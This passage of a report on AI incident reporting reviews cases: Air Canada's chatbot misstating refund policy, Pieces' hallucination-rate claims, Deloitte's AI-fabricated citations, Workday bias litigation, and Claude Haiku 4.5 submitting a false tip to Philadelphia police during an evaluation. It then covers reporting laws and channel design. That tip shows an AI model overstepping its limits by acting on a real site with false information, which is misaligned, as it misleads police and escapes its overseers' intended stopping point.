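Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to know which parts of the site were accurate. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of software the chatbot was. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline's case and accepted Moffatt's figure. Milgrom's buyer makes the same assumption when a salesman leaves something out.

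Air Canada could have found the contradiction with a local test, the fifth of the eight facts, by asking the chatbot common refund questions and comparing the answers with the airline's policy pages. Three days after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. But the airline still refused the refund. Whoever answers an incident channel needs the authority to remedy the harm to the person who complained, as well as to get the software fixed.

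### Error rates in hospital software

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries of patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These two limits are equal, so the figures alone do not show how a critical error differs from a severe one. They also do not show whether the company counted errors per summary, per sentence or in some other way.

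Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, found the claims "likely inaccurate" and reached a five-year settlement with the company, Pieces, in September 2024. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. No court ruled on the rate's accuracy, so the public still does not know the true rate.

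A hospital would find this claim easier to refute than to confirm. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. But if the claim were true, a hospital that checked only 1,000 summaries would have about a 1% chance of finding a severe error, so finding one or two would be a good reason to doubt the claim. A hospital that published a local test, with its sample size and its definition of an error, could have raised that doubt before the attorney general did.

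### Deloitte's corrected report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules was working as intended. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. According to Fortune (2025), a researcher named Rudge identified the errors and the *Australian Financial Review* first reported them. The department's *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information) include a journalist's enquiry of 22 August. One of the supposed authors had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist.

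Deloitte explained the cause of the errors in a letter of 2 September to another department, now public as the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. Its staff had used two AI tools, ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, to complete citations and shorten a summary of a court case. The employment department had agreed to a different use, analysing computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on the department's own cloud account. Deloitte wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. The department replied that nobody had told it AI was the cause, and it demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte refunded the money, a little over a fifth of a contract worth about A$440,000.

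The reissued report of 26 September disclosed the use of AI, but the disclosure may have misled readers about what went wrong. According to Deloitte's list of changes, the new passage on methods covers only the code-analysis tool that the department had approved. The list mentions no disclosure of the tools that Deloitte blamed for the false citations. The department published another corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*.

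Deloitte's account of its checking also changed. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October apology, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts could be true if the review was superficial.

The problem might have been exposed before publication if Deloitte had listed the tasks it used AI for and named whoever had compared each citation with its source. The client would have seen that AI was completing footnotes, and anyone with a library catalogue could then have checked a few. A general statement that Deloitte had used AI would not have exposed the problem.

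### Court-ordered disclosure in the Workday case

More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, whose products include one for managing recruitment. Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing the company in a federal court in California, alleging that its AI features discriminate on grounds including race, age and disability. The court has not decided whether they do, but the case has shown how hard it is for applicants to learn whether AI played any part in their rejection.

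Job applicants know which employers rejected them, but usually not which of those employers had turned on Workday's AI features. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), Judge Rita Lin told Workday to list the employers that had used the features since September 2020. The list went not to the applicants but to an independent administrator, who would compare it with applicants' forms. According to HR Dive, Workday had argued that disclosing its customers could be unfair to them and affect its own competitive position. Lin ordered Workday to pay for a second round of checks if the list proved incomplete.

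The applicants had less success when they requested the data from Workday's bias tests. The company states in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it performs such tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 29 May 2026. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Mentioning the tests in the fact sheet did not remove that protection. Maatman, Brown and Underwood therefore advise other companies to run bias tests under legal direction.

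A vendor can therefore advertise a test and lawfully withhold the results from people suing over the bias it was meant to detect. Even a court, which has more power to obtain evidence than any other outsider, may be unable to check the claim. A buyer who reads "we test for bias" should ask for the results before signing.

Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday controlled the data. Some of the employers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

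On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse class-action status and break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them. Workday adds that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin is due to hear Workday's arguments on 9 March 2027.

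If Workday is right about those employers, applicants cannot tell from a rejection letter that AI was involved. Each of the 112 employers could have published the first two facts, with the feature's name, what it was used for and the date it was switched on. Applicants could then have found out for themselves which employers used it.

### A false tip to the police

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, Fortune, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The article says the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases, although it had none.

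Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police system had marked the message as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In a report published that week, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. The company has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

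Anthropic was both provider and deployer here. The police had no obvious way of knowing who had sent the tip, so they could hardly have complained sooner. The missing fact concerned human oversight, specifically who checks what the model submits to other people's websites and how soon. If Anthropic had promised a weekly check and kept to it, somebody would have seen the form in July.

### How far five cases go

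These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how common they are. To estimate how often Air Canada's chatbot misled passengers, for example, somebody would need to know how many refund questions it answered.

The evidence also varies in strength. Deloitte and Anthropic admitted their errors. Air Canada lost after a tribunal weighed the evidence, though a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Pieces denies that its claim was false, and the allegations against Workday are untested.

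Cases like these also over-represent mistakes that outsiders have evidence of. Moffatt had a screenshot, and academics could look up Deloitte's citations. A family whose medical letter was left out of a summary has no such evidence and is much less likely to appear in a court record. Five cases are enough to justify asking an organisation for a particular fact, but they cannot show which organisations or products fail most often.

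### Who must report an incident

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems in use. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Article 73 sets deadlines for the provider's report to the authority, and a deployer that cannot reach the provider must follow Article 73 itself.

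| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
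| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours |

The two American laws apply only to companies that develop the most capable models, so a city that rents a model has no duty under either. The laws concern "critical safety incidents", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A summary that omits a doctor's letter would not count as one, and the false tip in Philadelphia probably would not have counted in California either, since nobody was hurt.

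California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it does not address slow detection, which was half of the police's complaint. The European deadline also depends on when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the housing office leaves complaints unread, it may not learn of a serious incident. Once the European duties for high-risk systems begin, a working incident channel will be one of the main ways a deployer learns that it has something to report.

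None of these rules promises a reply to the person who noticed the mistake.

### What a channel needs

An incident channel needs a public address, and the organisation has to state who may use it, what counts as an incident and when to expect a reply. It also needs a route to the provider, and a published count of reports and outcomes. The housing office could publish this, with invented details:

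> Anyone, including applicants, relatives, support workers and our own staff, may report a mistake through our web form, by telephone or by post. You can report a summary that left something out or got it wrong, an application that seems to be in the wrong place in the queue, or information that went to the wrong person. You do not have to show that software caused the problem. A named team will reply within five working days and can correct your application. If the software may be at fault, we tell the software company within two working days, without giving your name, and send you its answer. From July to September 2026 we received 14 reports. We confirmed nine, rejected four and are still investigating one. We moved six applications up the queue and sent five reports to the software company, which changed its product once.

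Staff belong on the list because caseworkers see summaries that applicants may never see. The definition of an incident should describe what a person can notice. A family can tell that the office overlooked their doctor's letter, but not whether a language model, a scanner or a caseworker caused the mistake. If the form accepted only "AI errors", many people with useful information would assume it was not meant for them.

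A channel for reporting faults to the software company matters because the same fault may affect other customers. If the 200-word limit is cutting off medical letters in this city, it may be doing the same elsewhere, and only the company can see all the reports. The office would need a contract clause requiring the company to respond.

### Testing a channel

Anyone can test a reporting channel by sending a report and timing the reply. The New York State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they phoned the city's 311 line about hiring tools. Outsiders should send a genuine report or an ordinary question, such as which model version summarised an application, because an invented incident would waste the time of staff who help applicants.

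The tester should record when they sent the message, when any automatic receipt arrived, when a person replied, and whether the reply dealt with the question. An automatic receipt does not meet a promise to reply within five working days. The tester should also try the telephone and the post, because an office may watch its web form closely and neglect its other channels. If the report concerned the product, the tester can ask for the date the office forwarded it, then request the correspondence under a public records law.

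One quick reply shows only that the channel worked once. A channel that ignores half its messages has a one-in-four chance of answering both of two test messages, but only about a one-in-1,000 chance of answering all of ten. Several people could share the work by each sending a real question in a different week. Staff who recognise a test may answer it faster than a family's message, so the testers should not all write from the same university address.

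### When the count is zero

Suppose the housing office had published a count of zero for those three months. This could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody knew about the channel, or that nobody read the messages.

A rough calculation can help separate these explanations. The office handled 1,840 applications in that period. If 7% of the summaries left out something important, as in the June test, about 129 were faulty. Most families never see their summary, so suppose one affected family in ten finds out and one in ten of those reports it. The office would then expect one or two reports, and would receive none about 27% of the time even if it read every message. Under these assumptions, receiving no reports is very weak evidence that the summaries are good.

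Now suppose the office prints the summary in every decision letter. If half of the affected families notice the omission and a fifth of those report it, the office should expect about 13 reports. The chance of receiving none would be less than one in 100,000. Unless the summaries had become much better, receiving none would almost certainly mean the channel was broken. So the office needs to give the number of reports beside the number of decisions, and should state how it tells people the channel exists.

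A rising number of reports is just as easy to misread. Reports may increase because the software has become worse, or because the office has started printing the reporting address on its letters. Punishing an office for a high count would give it a reason to make the reporting form harder to find.

The tests above can also expose a false count. If a support worker reported a mistake in August and has the receipt, a published total of zero for July to September is wrong.
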